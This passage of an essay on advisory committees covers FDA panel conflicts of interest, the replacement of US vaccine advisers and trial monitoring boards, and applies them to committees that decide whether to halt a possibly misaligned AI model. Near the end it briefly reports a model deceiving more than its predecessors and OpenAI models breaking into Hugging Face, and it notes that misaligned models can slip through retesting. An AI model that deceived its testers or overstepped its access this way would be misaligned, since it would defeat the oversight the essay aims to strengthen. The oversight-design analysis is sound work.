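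An earlier report, Golec and Cooper's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2015), tried to measure whether votes were right by comparing them with the FDA's final decisions and with investors' expectations. Members with conflicts were about 40% less likely than other members to disagree with an FDA decision to approve a drug. But agreement with the FDA doesn't show that a vote was right, because the FDA decides after hearing the panel and had once approved Vioxx and Bextra. Agreement with approvals is also a poor test for bias towards approval, because a member who always voted yes would never disagree with an approval. According to the report, its data, if anything, link conflicts with fewer votes for approval, which counts against that kind of bias.

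All the main contributors to this dispute had a stake in it. The institute that published the 2015 report received corporate donations, and a Pfizer lawyer sat on the board that reviewed its work. Lurie worked for a group campaigning for stricter rules. The FDA, whose policy was under attack, paid for the 2009 study. The studies' numbers differ less than the conclusions their backers drew from them.

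How much expertise a panel loses by excluding people with conflicts of interest depends on the field. Another analysis for the FDA concluded that panels without any conflicts would be expensive and slow to assemble and would probably exclude many of the best-qualified candidates, according to The Gray Sheet's *Study Supports FDA Advisory Committee Conflict-Of-Interest Waivers*. Lurie and colleagues counter that 7 of the 16 committees they studied kept their conflict rates at or below 20%. The rates ranged from 10% on the reproductive health committee to 51% on the anaesthetics committee, so some committees had more room to be strict than others.

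### Selection, undisclosed ties and close votes

Financial ties aren't assigned at random, so each side's results could reflect who gets them. A company is likely to invite doctors who already think well of its drug onto its advisory board. Their later votes for the drug would then express that existing opinion, and the odds ratio of 4.97 would overstate the effect of the money. Selection could also explain the reversed result on Cooper and Golec's broader measure. A broad definition includes many prominent researchers who have worked for a range of companies, and they may judge drugs more critically than their colleagues do.

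It may not matter much when choosing a committee whether a member's financial tie or her prior opinion came first, because someone who was always likely to support the sponsor adds little information in either case. The order matters more for the remedy. Selling her shares could make her a better judge if money changes votes, but if companies pick people who already agree with them, it would make her look independent without changing how she votes.

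Screening distorts the evidence in the other direction. At the time of Lurie's study, the FDA automatically excluded anyone who had more than $100,000, or more than 15% of their net worth, invested in an affected company. Among the members who remained, 70% of investments were worth $25,000 or less. The studies therefore measure the effect of ties that the FDA considered tolerable, and larger ties may have a greater effect.

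Undisclosed ties also affect the comparison. If some members of the "no ties" group have ties, the two groups will look more alike than they are. Most of the data come from members' own declarations, and the form covered consulting and speaking for only the previous 12 months. Lurie and colleagues requested the forms, but the FDA refused to release them. Another gap in the data concerns consumer and patient representatives, whose organisations may receive money from drug companies. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) point out in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* that the FDA has paid less attention to such indirect ties.

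Outsiders still cannot easily check how the FDA handles conflicts of interest. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), an audit for Congress, examined 17 meetings held between 2018 and 2025 by the committees that review opioids. The FDA invited about 29 members to each. Across all 17, its conflict reviews led to 15 recusals and one financial waiver, and it let members take part seven times despite an appearance of partiality. The FDA had still not published final guidance on how it makes these decisions, more than 13 years after a law required it. Because waivers are now rare, newer meetings include few votes by members with acknowledged conflicts, so researchers have to rely largely on older meetings.

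Members of the public who testify before panels can also have financial ties. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (2026), a review of 18 studies, found mixed evidence on whether panel members' ties were associated with their votes. Speakers with ties, however, were consistently much more likely to support the product, with odds ratios from 3.0 to 6.1. Companies can pay for supporters to attend, which probably explains much of this difference. Lurie and colleagues counted 47 instances in which a sponsor had flown in a speaker. Even a panel whose members have no ties can therefore hear a biased selection of speakers.

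The average effect is so small that it can change only the closest votes. Product panels in the 2009 study had about 12 members, and on the median panel in Pham-Kanter's data about 13% had a conflict, which would be one or two people. If each became ten percentage points more likely to vote yes, the panel would gain less than a fifth of a vote on average. Finding few reversals is therefore consistent with finding bias in individuals.

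Nearly a third of the 2005 panel's members had ties and its majorities were small, the two conditions that make a reversal likely. But the average effect of ties cannot explain the panel's vote on Vioxx. Of the 22 members without ties, 36% supported the drug. At the average odds ratio of 1.49, support among the ten members with ties would have been 46%, or four or five votes, but nine of them voted for it. The average effect would have led the panel to reject Vioxx by about 19 votes to 13.

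Either the ties on that panel were unusually powerful, or the ten differed from their colleagues in some other way. The FDA had combined its arthritis committee with its drug safety committee for the meeting. Arthritis specialists may be more likely than safety experts to work for the makers of painkillers, and also more likely to value painkillers because they have seen patients benefit. The published counts do not separate the two committees, so they are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

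Lurie thinks a reversed result is the wrong test. "Certainly we would never accept anything like that in a jury," he told the Los Angeles Times, adding that a member with a conflict may sway the person in the next seat. The economist John Calfee, who sometimes consulted for industry, replied in the same article that leading doctors seemed to put their reputations ahead of their finances. In 2024 testimony to the FDA for CSPI, Lurie described the relationship he had found as "small".

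### From drug companies to AI developers

Nobody has measured how financial ties affect votes on halting an AI model, so applying these findings to AI requires inference. An employee who owns shares in one developer, or an investor in it, resembles a panel member whose only ties are to the sponsor. A researcher paid by several developers resembles a member with mixed ties.

The FDA figures are probably too low for employees, who can hold far larger stakes than the FDA allowed and also depend on the developer for their salaries. Only two of the 212 ties to sponsors that Ackerley and colleagues recorded were jobs. A panel's vote may also matter less to a drug company than a halt would to an AI developer. In *What's the "Interest" in FDA Drug Advisory Committee Conflicts of Interest?*, Golec and Vernon (2009) found that panel meetings had weak or statistically insignificant effects on the companies'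 share prices, so some members with shares may have had little to gain from their votes. A developer that earns most of its money from its newest model could lose much more from a halt.

The number of members with ties matters as much as the strength of each tie. FDA panels usually had one or two such members, but everyone on a developer's internal committee may own shares in the company. The five-member committee from earlier sections has a threshold of three, and its unbiased members are right 80% of the time. Suppose that ties raise a member's odds of voting to continue by the same ratios that Pham-Kanter found for votes in favour of a drug.

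| Members with ties to the developer | Missed halts | False halts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| One, with an odds ratio of 1.49 | 6.9% | 4.9% |
| One, with an odds ratio of 4.97 | 11.2% | 3.5% |
| All five, with an odds ratio of 1.49 | 12.7% | 2.4% |
| All five, with an odds ratio of 4.97 | 60.1% | 0.1% |

A bias that has little effect when one committee member holds it more than doubles the rate of missed halts when all five do. So the finding that financial ties rarely changed the result on FDA panels gives little reassurance about a committee whose members all own shares in the company.

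The same model gives a rough estimate of how much expertise is worth giving up to remove a conflict of interest. Suppose the company can replace a conflicted member with an outsider who has no conflict but knows less. If the two kinds of error matter equally and the conflict is of the ordinary kind (1.49), the outsider must be right 79% of the time to do as well, so it would make little sense to give up a real expert. If the conflict is as strong as a seat on a sponsor's advisory board (4.97), an outsider who is right 70% of the time does as well. If one model in ten is misaligned and a missed halt is 20 times as bad as a false one, 60% is enough. A company should therefore be strict about strong conflicts, even if it loses some expertise, and more relaxed about weak ones. It also has to fill the seat, since an empty one can count as a vote to continue.

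Members with mixed ties seem like a reasonable compromise for a decision about one company's model, because they know the field and have less at stake in that company. They would be a worse choice for decisions that affect every developer, such as an industry-wide pause or a strict new release standard. At the time of the 2005 panel, for example, Novartis competed with Merck and Pfizer but was trying to bring a drug of the same kind to market, so it stood to gain if the panel found such drugs acceptable. Similarly, an adviser to three AI developers may be impartial between them and still have a financial reason to oppose a rule that would slow them all.

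## Industry seats and the replacement of US vaccine advisers

Some people can influence a committee's decision without voting on it. FDA panels usually include a nonvoting industry representative, who works for a company and joins the discussion. The official who appoints the voting members can have far more influence. In June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the government's vaccine advisory committee and chose their successors.

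### A seat without a vote

The FDA Modernization Act of 1997 requires industry representatives on newly formed drug panels. The Pink Sheet reported that the FDA then also added them to its existing panels for drugs and biological products, although it acknowledged that the law did not require this.

According to an older FDA web page, the industry representative speaks for the affected industry as a whole, not for the company whose product is under review. A committee of peers selects the representative, usually for a four-year term. If the committee chooses nobody within 60 days, the FDA commissioner fills the seat.

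Under the regulation reproduced in LegalFix's *Rights and responsibilities of nonvoting members of advisory committees*, she may vote only on procedural matters, such as approving minutes and setting meeting dates. She may not give a presentation during a hearing, engage in "unseemly advocacy" or try to exert undue influence over other members, according to FindLaw's page of the same title. The commissioner can remove her if she does any of these.

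The seat carries no vote because the FDA wants independent advice from its panels. The eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, describes an advisory committee as a source of independent expertise and not an advocate for any particular interest, whereas an industry representative is there to advocate for the industry. The FDA also exempts the representative from the conflict-of-interest law for financial interests she shares with the industry. It reasons that because she represents those interests and has no vote, they are "too remote and inconsequential" to matter, in the words of the regulation on LegalFix. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with the ban on undue influence, which would be unnecessary if only votes mattered.

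The case for an industry seat is that doctors and academics may not know how companies make a drug or why they usually design a trial in a certain way. An industry representative can correct a mistake before it affects the vote, and the other members can discount what she says because they know whom she represents. But the company under review already has its own scientists in the room to correct mistakes about its product. The representative gives the industry a second voice, and because she speaks as a colleague rather than an applicant, members may not notice how much her framing of a question has affected them.

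In the five-member committee from earlier sections, with a threshold of three, one member with an ordinary financial tie (an odds ratio of 1.49) raises the rate of missed halts from 5.8% to 6.9%. A non-voting speaker would cause the same increase by raising each member's chance of wrongly voting to continue from 20% to just 21.4%. To match the effect of a member who always votes to continue, she would have to raise it to 31%. Denying a persuasive speaker a vote is therefore a weak safeguard, because she can still influence all five members.

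She may still be worth hearing. Suppose her knowledge raises each of the five members' accuracy from 80% to 85%, but her enthusiasm tilts them all towards continuing, again with an odds ratio of 1.49. Missed halts rise from 5.8% to 6.4%, while false halts fall from 5.8% to 1.0%. If one model in ten is misaligned, the committee does better with her unless a missed halt is more than about 66 times as bad as a false one. A company worried that a missed halt would be worse than that could take her facts in writing and keep her out of the discussion.

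### The FDA's 2025 directive

In April 2025 the FDA announced that it would limit advisory committee membership for employees of companies it regulates, "where statutorily allowed". Its new commissioner, Marty Makary, said that having them as official members "represents a cozy relationship that is concerning to many Americans". MedTech Dive reported that company employees may still attend meetings and present their views.

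Serebrov (2025) wrote in *Clarification* that the directive might barely affect the make-up of the drug and device panels. The health policy researcher Genevieve Kanter told BioSpace that she did not expect much effect either (*Banning Industry From FDA Adcomms Won’t ‘Move the Needle Much’*). The industry representatives already had no votes, and the 1997 law protects some of their seats. If the FDA still reads that law as it did when it added the unprotected seats, it could remove representatives from panels that existed before 1997 but not from newer ones.

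The FDA also said it would give patients and caregivers a larger role. That could again seat people with links to industry money, this time with a vote. Kanter and Mankowitz looked for drug companies among the donors to organisations affiliated with patient and consumer representatives at 234 FDA drug panel meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38% of meetings, at least one of these representatives was active in an organisation with drug company funding. At 11%, the funding came from the sponsor of the drug under review.

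These figures are probably too low, because Kanter and Mankowitz assumed that an organisation had no drug company donors if they could not find any. Ties to sponsors often went undisclosed at meetings. The FDA's disclosure form covers these ties in a catch-all section that takes up about 2% of the form, so some representatives may not have realised they should report them.

### Who speaks and whether it matters

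Members of the public who testify before FDA panels have no vote either, and those with ties to the sponsor are much more likely than others to support its product. This and the figures on patient groups show who speaks and what they favour, but not that they change anyone's vote. A promising drug may attract more grateful patients, more company money to fly them in and more votes for approval, even if the testimony persuades nobody. Kanter and Mankowitz likewise leave open whether the ties they found affect a panel's proceedings or the FDA's decisions.

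Kanter and Mankowitz quote the FDA's view that "the main impact each member provides" is a contribution to the discussion. The jury experiments also give reason to expect that speaking has an effect, but their volunteers had only private clues and what the others told them. Panel members can check a speaker's claims against hundreds of pages of evidence, and many have heard similar testimony before.

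A committee could measure the effect with little effort. Before and after a developer's representative speaks, each member would privately write down how likely she thinks it is that the model is misaligned. Over many meetings, the changes would show how far such speakers move opinion and in which direction. They would not show whether members' judgments had improved, because a representative can change minds for a good reason, for example by exposing a faulty test.

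### How Kennedy replaced the vaccine advisers

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, on which vaccines people should get. Its votes are formally advisory, but they have legal consequences. For example, insurers must cover recommended vaccines at no charge.

When Kennedy dismissed the members, he argued that public distrust and perceived conflicts of interest had undermined vaccine policy, according to RISE Health's *Federal judge stops HHS, CDC vaccine policy overhaul*. In *History and Evolution of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices*, Smith, Hinman and Pickering (2014) describe the committee's rigorous screening for real and perceived conflicts, and say that vaccine makers gave no financial or other support to the committee or its members. Their article appeared in the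 CDC's own journal and describes its policy rather than counting how many members had conflicts in practice. Kennedy dismissed members whether or not they had conflicts.

The most detailed public account of what followed comes from Brian Murphy, a federal judge in Boston who heard a challenge from the American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups. His *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) describes the usual way of choosing members, which took about two years. The CDC invited nominations from medical organisations, universities and former members. Candidates submitted letters of recommendation and ethics forms, and a steering committee reviewed them in depth.

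Kennedy named his first replacements two days after the dismissals and added others over the following months. Murphy calculated that the search took less than four months, even if it began on the day Kennedy took office. It involved limited outreach and no public notice inviting nominations.

By March 2026 the committee had 15 members. Murphy said that six of them, on the most generous reading, had meaningful experience with vaccines. The others included a psychiatrist, a transplant surgeon, an emergency doctor and a professor of operations management. Murphy accepted that many were experts in their own fields, but the committee's charter requires knowledge of vaccines or immunisation.

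Kennedy also removed people who had no vote. Medical organisations had long sent representatives to the working groups that review research and draft the recommendations the committee votes on. He excluded some of them on the grounds that their organisations were "special interest groups". Like the FDA's directive on company employees, their exclusion makes sense only if people can influence a decision without voting on it.

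### The new committee's votes

The new members voted to change the committee's official recommendations at meetings in June, September and December 2025.

| Subject | Change the new committee voted for |
|---|---|
| Flu vaccines (June) | Manufacturers should stop using the preservative thimerosal |
| COVID-19 vaccine (September) | From routine to a decision between patient and clinician |
| Hepatitis B vaccine for newborns whose mothers test negative (December) | From a general recommendation to an individual decision by parents |

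In September the committee also advised against giving children under four a combined vaccine for measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox (Lee, 2025, *The Childhood Vaccine Schedule May Soon Change. Here's What to Know*).

The old and new members thus gave different advice on the same questions within months of each other. This is consistent with the appointments having decided the results but does not prove it, because a committee can also change its advice when the evidence changes. Murphy did not rule on whether the evidence justified the votes. The new members did not all agree. They postponed the hepatitis B vote in September, and three of the eleven who voted in December opposed the change. But an appointing official needs only six reliable votes out of eleven to decide the result.

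In May 2025, before the dismissals, Kennedy ordered the CDC to stop recommending the COVID-19 vaccine to pregnant women and healthy children. He did not consult ACIP. In January 2026 his department cut the number of routine childhood vaccines from 17 to 11, again without ACIP. *Amicus Brief Public Health and Administrative Law Scholars* (2026) argues that the CDC cannot lawfully act without an ACIP recommendation, and that a recommendation is valid only if the committee follows its own rules.

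### The court rulings

On 16 March 2026 Murphy suspended the appointments of 13 of the 15 members, every vote the new committee had taken, and the January changes to the childhood schedule. He found that the challengers would probably succeed in showing that the committee broke a federal law requiring advisory committees to be "fairly balanced", and that the department had given no reason for abandoning its own selection procedures. The ruling was preliminary, and Murphy did not decide the more serious accusation that Kennedy had exerted undue influence over the committee, so the ruling does not establish that Kennedy picked members for how they would vote.

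The government replied that the new members all had advanced degrees and came from a wide range of clinical and research backgrounds. That variety could help, because vaccine specialists may share blind spots that a majority vote cannot correct. But someone with no background in vaccines may be wrong more often than right on a technical question about vaccine safety. A panel could combine variety with expertise by adding a few outsiders to a core of specialists.

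The government also argued, as its *Defendants' Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026) recounts, that a court should suspend only enough appointments to restore balance. Murphy refused because he would then have been choosing the committee himself. He considered the whole selection process tainted and left the department free to appoint a lawful committee.

The administration appealed against only the part of the order that suspended the 13 members. Appeal judges questioned the order's legal basis at a hearing on 6 October, according to Raymond (2026) in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*. The chief judge, David Barron, said the order did not explain why Murphy had the authority to block the appointees. The government's lawyer said the department feared that a court would also block any new appointees. The medical groups' lawyer said the suspension protected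 public health.

ACIP had not met since March and had cancelled two meetings. Stobbe (2026) reported in *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy* that the CDC had stopped making decisions on vaccines by late September. The dispute over membership had therefore left the country without a working committee, and in November the IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026) still described the policy questions as open.

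### Exclusion by rule and replacement at discretion

*The National Immunization Technical Advisory Group in Israel* describes the conflict rules set in advance for the country's vaccine advisers. Members who run a vaccine trial or sit on its monitoring board may present data on that vaccine but may not join the discussion or vote. They may discuss other vaccines from the same manufacturer but may not vote on them. The head of the group asks members to declare their interests at the start of each meeting, and the minutes, which include each speaker's remarks, are public.

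Such a rule applies to members regardless of their opinions, and outsiders can check whether the chair followed it. The FDA's 2025 directive also applies regardless of opinion, since it covers all employees of regulated companies, including any who would have opposed a drug. Kennedy's dismissals did not depend on individual opinions either, because he removed all 17 members. He used his discretion mainly in choosing their successors. If he had left that choice to the usual process, he would have had much less control over later votes, though the committee might have been empty for a long time.

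A government answers to voters for its health policy, so it has a fair claim to discretion in choosing its advisers. Discretion can also keep a committee from in effect selecting its own successors and repeating its mistakes. Murphy accepted that agencies have wide latitude in choosing members. Membership rules can be abused too. A rule that barred anyone who had ever worked on a vaccine trial would look neutral but would exclude many of the people who understand vaccines best.

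Whoever appoints the five-member committee can influence its decision on an AI model. Suppose a chief executive who wants a release replaces some of the members with people who always vote to continue. The table gives the percentage of misaligned models that the committee then misses.

| Members replaced | One vote needed to halt | Two votes needed | Three votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03% | 0.7% | 5.8% |
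| One | 0.2% | 2.7% | 18.1% |
| Two | 0.8% | 10.4% | 48.8% |
| Three | 4.0% | 36.0% | 100% |
| Four | 20.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Five | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Requiring fewer votes for a halt makes the committee harder to capture, but it also leads to more false halts while the members are independent. No threshold helps once the chief executive has replaced all five members, as Kennedy did with all 17 vaccine advisers. The chief executive does not have to tell the new members how to vote, or even know them well, if their opinions are already public.

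A chief executive may be able to disable a committee just by dismissing its members. A committee without a quorum cannot halt anything, so if the default is to continue, the chief executive could leave the seats empty. There is more reason to fill them quickly if the default is to stop, because empty seats then block the release. A company that wants an independent committee therefore has to settle who can appoint and dismiss members, on what grounds, and how soon someone must fill a vacancy. It also has to make the committee's approval a condition of release, because otherwise the chief executive can go ahead without replacing anyone.

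## Committees that stop clinical trials

In a clinical trial, a small group of outside experts often reviews the results while patients are still taking the drug. This data monitoring committee advises the company or agency responsible for the trial (the sponsor) on whether to continue, change or stop it. The committee usually sees results that the sponsor does not.

An advisory group to the US National Institutes of Health proposed data monitoring committees in 1967. Somebody had to watch for harm during a trial, but the people who designed and ran it could not be expected to judge early results objectively. The FDA's current advice, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), was still listed as a draft in July 2026. American rules require a committee only for certain emergency trials in which some patients cannot give consent, but the FDA strongly recommends one whenever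 participants risk death or serious illness.

### From charter to recommendation

The committee and the sponsor agree on a charter, ideally before the first patient joins. It lists the questions the committee will answer, the recommendations it can make, who votes and how many members make a quorum. Agreeing early prevents anyone from adjusting the rules to suit the results. The DAMOCLES Study Group (2005), in *A proposed charter for clinical trial data monitoring committees*, reported a consensus that settling such matters in advance benefits all parties. The FDA also wants the charter to specify how members can be removed and how the agency will learn the reasons. A sponsor that followed this advice could still dismiss its committee, but it would have to give the agency its reasons.

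The sponsor or the trial's steering committee usually appoints the members. Most are doctors who know the disease or experts in running trials, and at least one is a statistician. Apart from their fees, they should have no continuing financial relationship with the sponsor or its direct competitors. People with strong views on the treatment are usually unsuitable too. The FDA acknowledges that defining independence too rigidly would exclude the most knowledgeable researchers.

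A statistician who is not on the committee prepares the interim results. Ideally she works for neither the sponsor nor the committee and takes no part in decisions about changing the trial, but she has to know the trial well enough to answer questions.

Meetings usually have two parts. The sponsor and the trial's doctors can attend the open session, which covers topics such as recruitment, dropouts and late data. Only the committee members and the statistician who prepared the results attend the closed session, where they compare patients on the drug with those in the control group, who receive a placebo or another treatment. The sponsor should not see this comparison, even if the groups are labelled only A and B. A sponsor that knew which group was ahead might change the trial or its analysis to suit the results, even without meaning to.

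The committee usually recommends continuing the trial. Its report may then be a single sentence, so that the sponsor learns nothing about the results. The committee can also recommend a lower dose, a warning to participants, a pause in enrolment until it resolves a doubt, or a complete stop. If it recommends a change, it gives the sponsor only the data needed to judge the recommendation.

The sponsor makes the final decision on whether to stop the trial. The FDA advises sponsors to report all of the committee's safety recommendations to the agency, and it may ask for the committee's records after the trial, so a sponsor takes some risk by ignoring a warning.

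Sponsors and investigators sometimes reject a committee's recommendation to stop a trial. Grant, Altman and colleagues (2005), in *Issues in data monitoring and interim analysis of trials*, describe an anonymised committee of six that recommended ending a trial because more data seemed unlikely to change the picture. The trial's coordinating committee continued it for another seven months, during which an apparent survival advantage for one treatment disappeared. Members were surprised to be overruled but saw no strong ethical objection, since neither treatment looked clearly worse. Overruling them would have been much harder to defend if patients had been dying on one of the treatments.

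### Why repeated looks cause false stops

The more often a committee checks a trial's results, the more chances it has to be misled by luck. Statisticians measure the difference between two groups with a z-score, which is the difference divided by its standard error. If a drug has no effect, a single analysis with a cut-off of 1.96 in either direction has a 5% chance of a false alarm.

Suppose instead that the committee looks five times, after equal amounts of new data, and stops the first time z passes 1.96. The chance of a false alarm is then 14.2%. Five independent looks would give 22.6% (1 − 0.95⁵), but the chance is lower here because each look includes all the earlier data. Ten looks raise it to 19.3%.

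A stopping boundary, set in advance, raises the standard of evidence to compensate. A common one, named after the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming, is strictest at the beginning. For five looks, the required z-score at look k is

z = 2.04 × √(5/k)

| Look | Chance of a false stop so far, if the cut-off stays at 1.96 | O'Brien–Fleming cut-off | Equivalent p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 4.56 | 0.000005 |
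| 2 | 8.3% | 3.23 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 10.7% | 2.63 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 12.6% | 2.28 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 14.2% | 2.04 | 0.041 |

The p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the drug does nothing. With these cut-offs, the chance of a false stop over all five looks is 5%. A trial with this strict early standard needs only about 3% more patients than one with a single analysis to be equally likely to detect a real effect. A constant cut-off of 2.41 would also keep the total at 5% and make early stops easier, but the trial might then need about 20% more patients.

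A strict stopping boundary can prevent a committee from ending a trial over an early difference that later disappears, as happened in an American trial of two AIDS drugs, ddI and ddC. By August 1991, the disease had progressed or the patient had died in 19 cases on ddI and 39 on ddC. The p-value was 0.009, which would have ended the trial under an ordinary 5% rule. The committee's O'Brien–Fleming guideline required about 0.001, so the trial continued. Thirteen months later, the counts were 157 on ddI and 152 on ddC, and slightly fewer patients had died on ddC.

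Waiting for stronger evidence can harm patients when a treatment's early lead is real. In a trial of the heart drug propranolol, z reached 2.24 in October 1979 and stayed above 1.96 at every later review. The committee waited until October 1981, when z was 2.82 and had crossed the stopping boundary. By then 183 patients on placebo had died, compared with 135 on propranolol. Stopping earlier would have let the placebo patients switch to propranolol sooner, but the committee would have been less certain that the drug worked.

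Most experts treat stopping boundaries as guidelines. In a British trial of a mattress for preventing pressure sores, the result crossed the boundary at the first analysis, but the committee continued because it wanted a larger trial and worried that judging a sore was subjective. The result fell back inside the boundary at the second analysis and crossed it again at the third. The final result favoured the same treatment as the first, so stopping at the first analysis would have given the right answer with weaker evidence.

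### A looser boundary for harm

A committee usually needs less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. Stopping for benefit may lead doctors to give the drug to many people outside the trial, and doctors need convincing evidence before they do that. Stopping for harm requires only enough evidence to show that continuing is no longer reasonable, and patients lose little from stopping if the drug has no proven advantage.

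A British lung cancer trial compared etoposide tablets with standard intravenous chemotherapy. At the interim analysis, 111 of 171 patients on the tablets had died, compared with 95 of 168 on the standard treatment. The death rate was an estimated 35% higher on the tablets, with a margin of error from 3% to 79%. This would have been weak evidence for declaring a new treatment better, but the tablets relieved symptoms no better than the standard treatment, so only their convenience could offset the extra deaths. The committee, which had no formal stopping rule, recommended closing the trial to new patients.

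The Women's Health Initiative, a large American trial of hormone treatment after the menopause, had a formal cut-off for breast cancer harm, a z-score of 2.32. In May 2002 the z-score was 3.19, and the committee recommended stopping the combination of oestrogen and progestin but not the rest of the trial. It had already arranged for participants to be warned in 2000 and 2001 about small increases in heart attacks, strokes and blood clots, while the balance of risks and benefits was still uncertain.

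A looser boundary leads to more false alarms. If a committee stopped for harm whenever z passed 1.96 at any of five looks at the data, it would stop about 7% of trials of harmless drugs, compared with 2.5% under a cut-off of 2.41. The FDA notes that when a drug seems to be working, it may be right to wait for firmer evidence of a side effect. The best boundary therefore depends on what patients would lose if the committee stopped the trial by mistake, just as the best voting threshold depends on how much harm each of the two errors would do.

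### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

*How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that a heart attack can leave the heart prone to extra beats, which may develop into a fatal loss of rhythm. Doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, and it seemed reasonable to expect them to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in 1987, tested this by giving heart attack survivors one of three drugs (encainide, flecainide or moricizine) or a placebo. It randomised only patients whose extra beats a drug had already suppressed, which was how doctors judged whether the drugs worked.

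The investigators' preliminary report, published in August 1989, gave these results for encainide and flecainide after an average of ten months:

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 730 | 725 |
| Died of a rhythm disturbance or survived a cardiac arrest | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Died of any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

A simple comparison of all deaths gives a z-score of about 3.9. That would fall short of the O'Brien–Fleming cut-off of 4.56 at the first of five looks but far exceed the constant cut-off of 2.41. A committee that required as much early evidence of harm as of benefit might therefore have let the trial continue while patients on the drugs died at more than twice the rate of those on placebo.

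There were reasons to stop besides the z-score. The drugs' only demonstrated benefit was fewer extra heartbeats, and the additional deaths showed that a reduction in these beats was a poor guide to survival. More data were also very unlikely to reverse a difference of 34 deaths and reveal a benefit large enough to justify the risk.

The halt covered only encainide and flecainide, which accounted for the excess deaths. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that a follow-up trial comparing moricizine with placebo also ended early, because there were more deaths and cardiac arrests on the drug. In hindsight the first halt was too narrow, but it was a reasonable decision because the 1989 results gave no comparable evidence against moricizine.

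Without the placebo group, the danger of flecainide might have gone unnoticed for years. Heart attack survivors often die of rhythm disturbances, so a doctor whose patient died while taking the drug would naturally have blamed the disease.

### Size, chairing and consensus

Grant and colleagues carried out the DAMOCLES project for Britain's National Health Service. They reviewed research on committees and small groups, surveyed trials and interviewed committee members.

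Data monitoring committees commonly had three to eight members. In interviews, experienced members generally preferred five or six, and no fewer than three. One pointed out that a badly chosen member has more influence on a committee of three than on a committee of five. A review of small-group research suggested six to twelve members, a range that came from groups that write medical guidelines. Studies of juries found that juries of six and twelve usually reach the same verdict. Size therefore seems to matter less than whether the members have different knowledge and use it.

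The evidence on chairing is more consistent. Groups with directive leaders use less of the available information and suggest fewer solutions. Grant and colleagues recommend an experienced, impartial chair who draws out the other members. But most of this research is about bosses, and very little is known about people who only chair a meeting. None of the interviewees who had chaired a data monitoring committee remembered anyone explaining the job to them.

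One anonymised committee had relevant expertise but made poor use of it. Its four members first met on a conference call to decide whether outside evidence should affect their trial. One interviewee remembered the call lasting about half an hour. The two people who spoke most, including the chair, knew nothing about the medical field. One of them argued forcefully that the trial must continue, while the two specialists were less certain and found it hard to contribute.

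Most committees seek consensus. Of 20 ongoing trials with committees, ten reported deciding by consensus and two by voting. One experienced member thought a committee that needed a vote on stopping should probably carry on until it was unanimous. This amounts to requiring unanimity to stop. The five-member committee missed about two-thirds of misaligned models under that rule when its members followed their own evidence. Discussion can reduce this danger, but only if evidence, rather than pressure, persuades doubtful members.

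Another committee's consensus hid a disagreement. Its four members were monitoring a new drug when weekly reports began to show excess deaths. They recommended stopping the trial, and the chair considered the decision clear-cut. Another member called it unanimous, although some had favoured it more strongly than others. Yet one member wanted to change the protocol instead and remembered being "a single dissenter". At least one person on the trial's steering committee also wanted to continue. The sponsor then withdrew its funding, so the argument ended and nobody learned whether a modified trial would have been safe. With a recorded vote, the steering committee would at least have known that the recommendation was not unanimous.

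Grant and colleagues support voting as long as a full discussion comes first. In jury research, early votes cut discussion short and increase pressure to conform. A unanimity rule makes jurors talk longer but usually doesn't change the verdict. The side that has a majority before discussion wins about 90% of the time. The researchers suggest secret votes early on, when members might otherwise conform too soon, and public votes later, when they are more likely to reconsider.

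These recommendations rest on weak evidence. Much of the small-group research used students or mock juries, and nobody compared data monitoring committees that voted with similar ones that sought consensus. The survey of completed trials found only seven with a formal committee and obtained full details from four. The researchers chose their four case studies because the decisions had been difficult, so the cases show how committees can fail but not how often. The interviews also took place before much of the growth in the use of these committees. The findings are a sensible guide to running a meeting, but they cannot show which voting rule produces the most correct decisions to stop a trial.

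### No control group and no agreed count

A trial committee's main advantage over a committee deciding on an AI model is better evidence. Trials randomly assign patients to the drug or a control group, so a large enough difference in deaths between the groups is probably due to the drug. A new AI model has no control group, and the nearest substitute is an earlier model that has taken the same tests. OpenAI used this kind of comparison to report that GPT-6.1 Astra deceived more often than its predecessors. The comparison can show that a new model is worse than the last one, but not that either is safe.

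Deaths are also easy to count, whereas testers may disagree about which of a model's answers were deceptive. Trial committees have trouble too when the outcome is complicated. One of the DAMOCLES cases concerned a treatment meant to help critically ill patients survive without severe disability. Deaths could be counted early, but disability took much longer to assess. The statisticians thought weighing one against the other was a clinical question, while the clinicians had expected the statisticians to have the answer.

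Some evidence needs no control group. The FDA notes that a single case can be enough to attribute certain severe reactions to a drug. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models was similar, because investigators could trace it to the models without comparing rates. But many heart attacks in older patients would happen without the drug, so only a comparison can show whether it causes more of them. A slightly higher rate of misleading answers from an AI model is closer to the heart attack case.

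Repeated testing of AI models raises the chance of a false alarm, as repeated looks at the data do in a clinical trial. If a safe model has a 5% chance of failing each of 20 independent tests, it has a 64% chance of failing at least one. Retesting can also let a dangerous model through. If a misaligned model has a 20% chance of passing a test and the results are independent, it has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. A company can reduce both risks by deciding in advance which tests count and how often it may repeat them.

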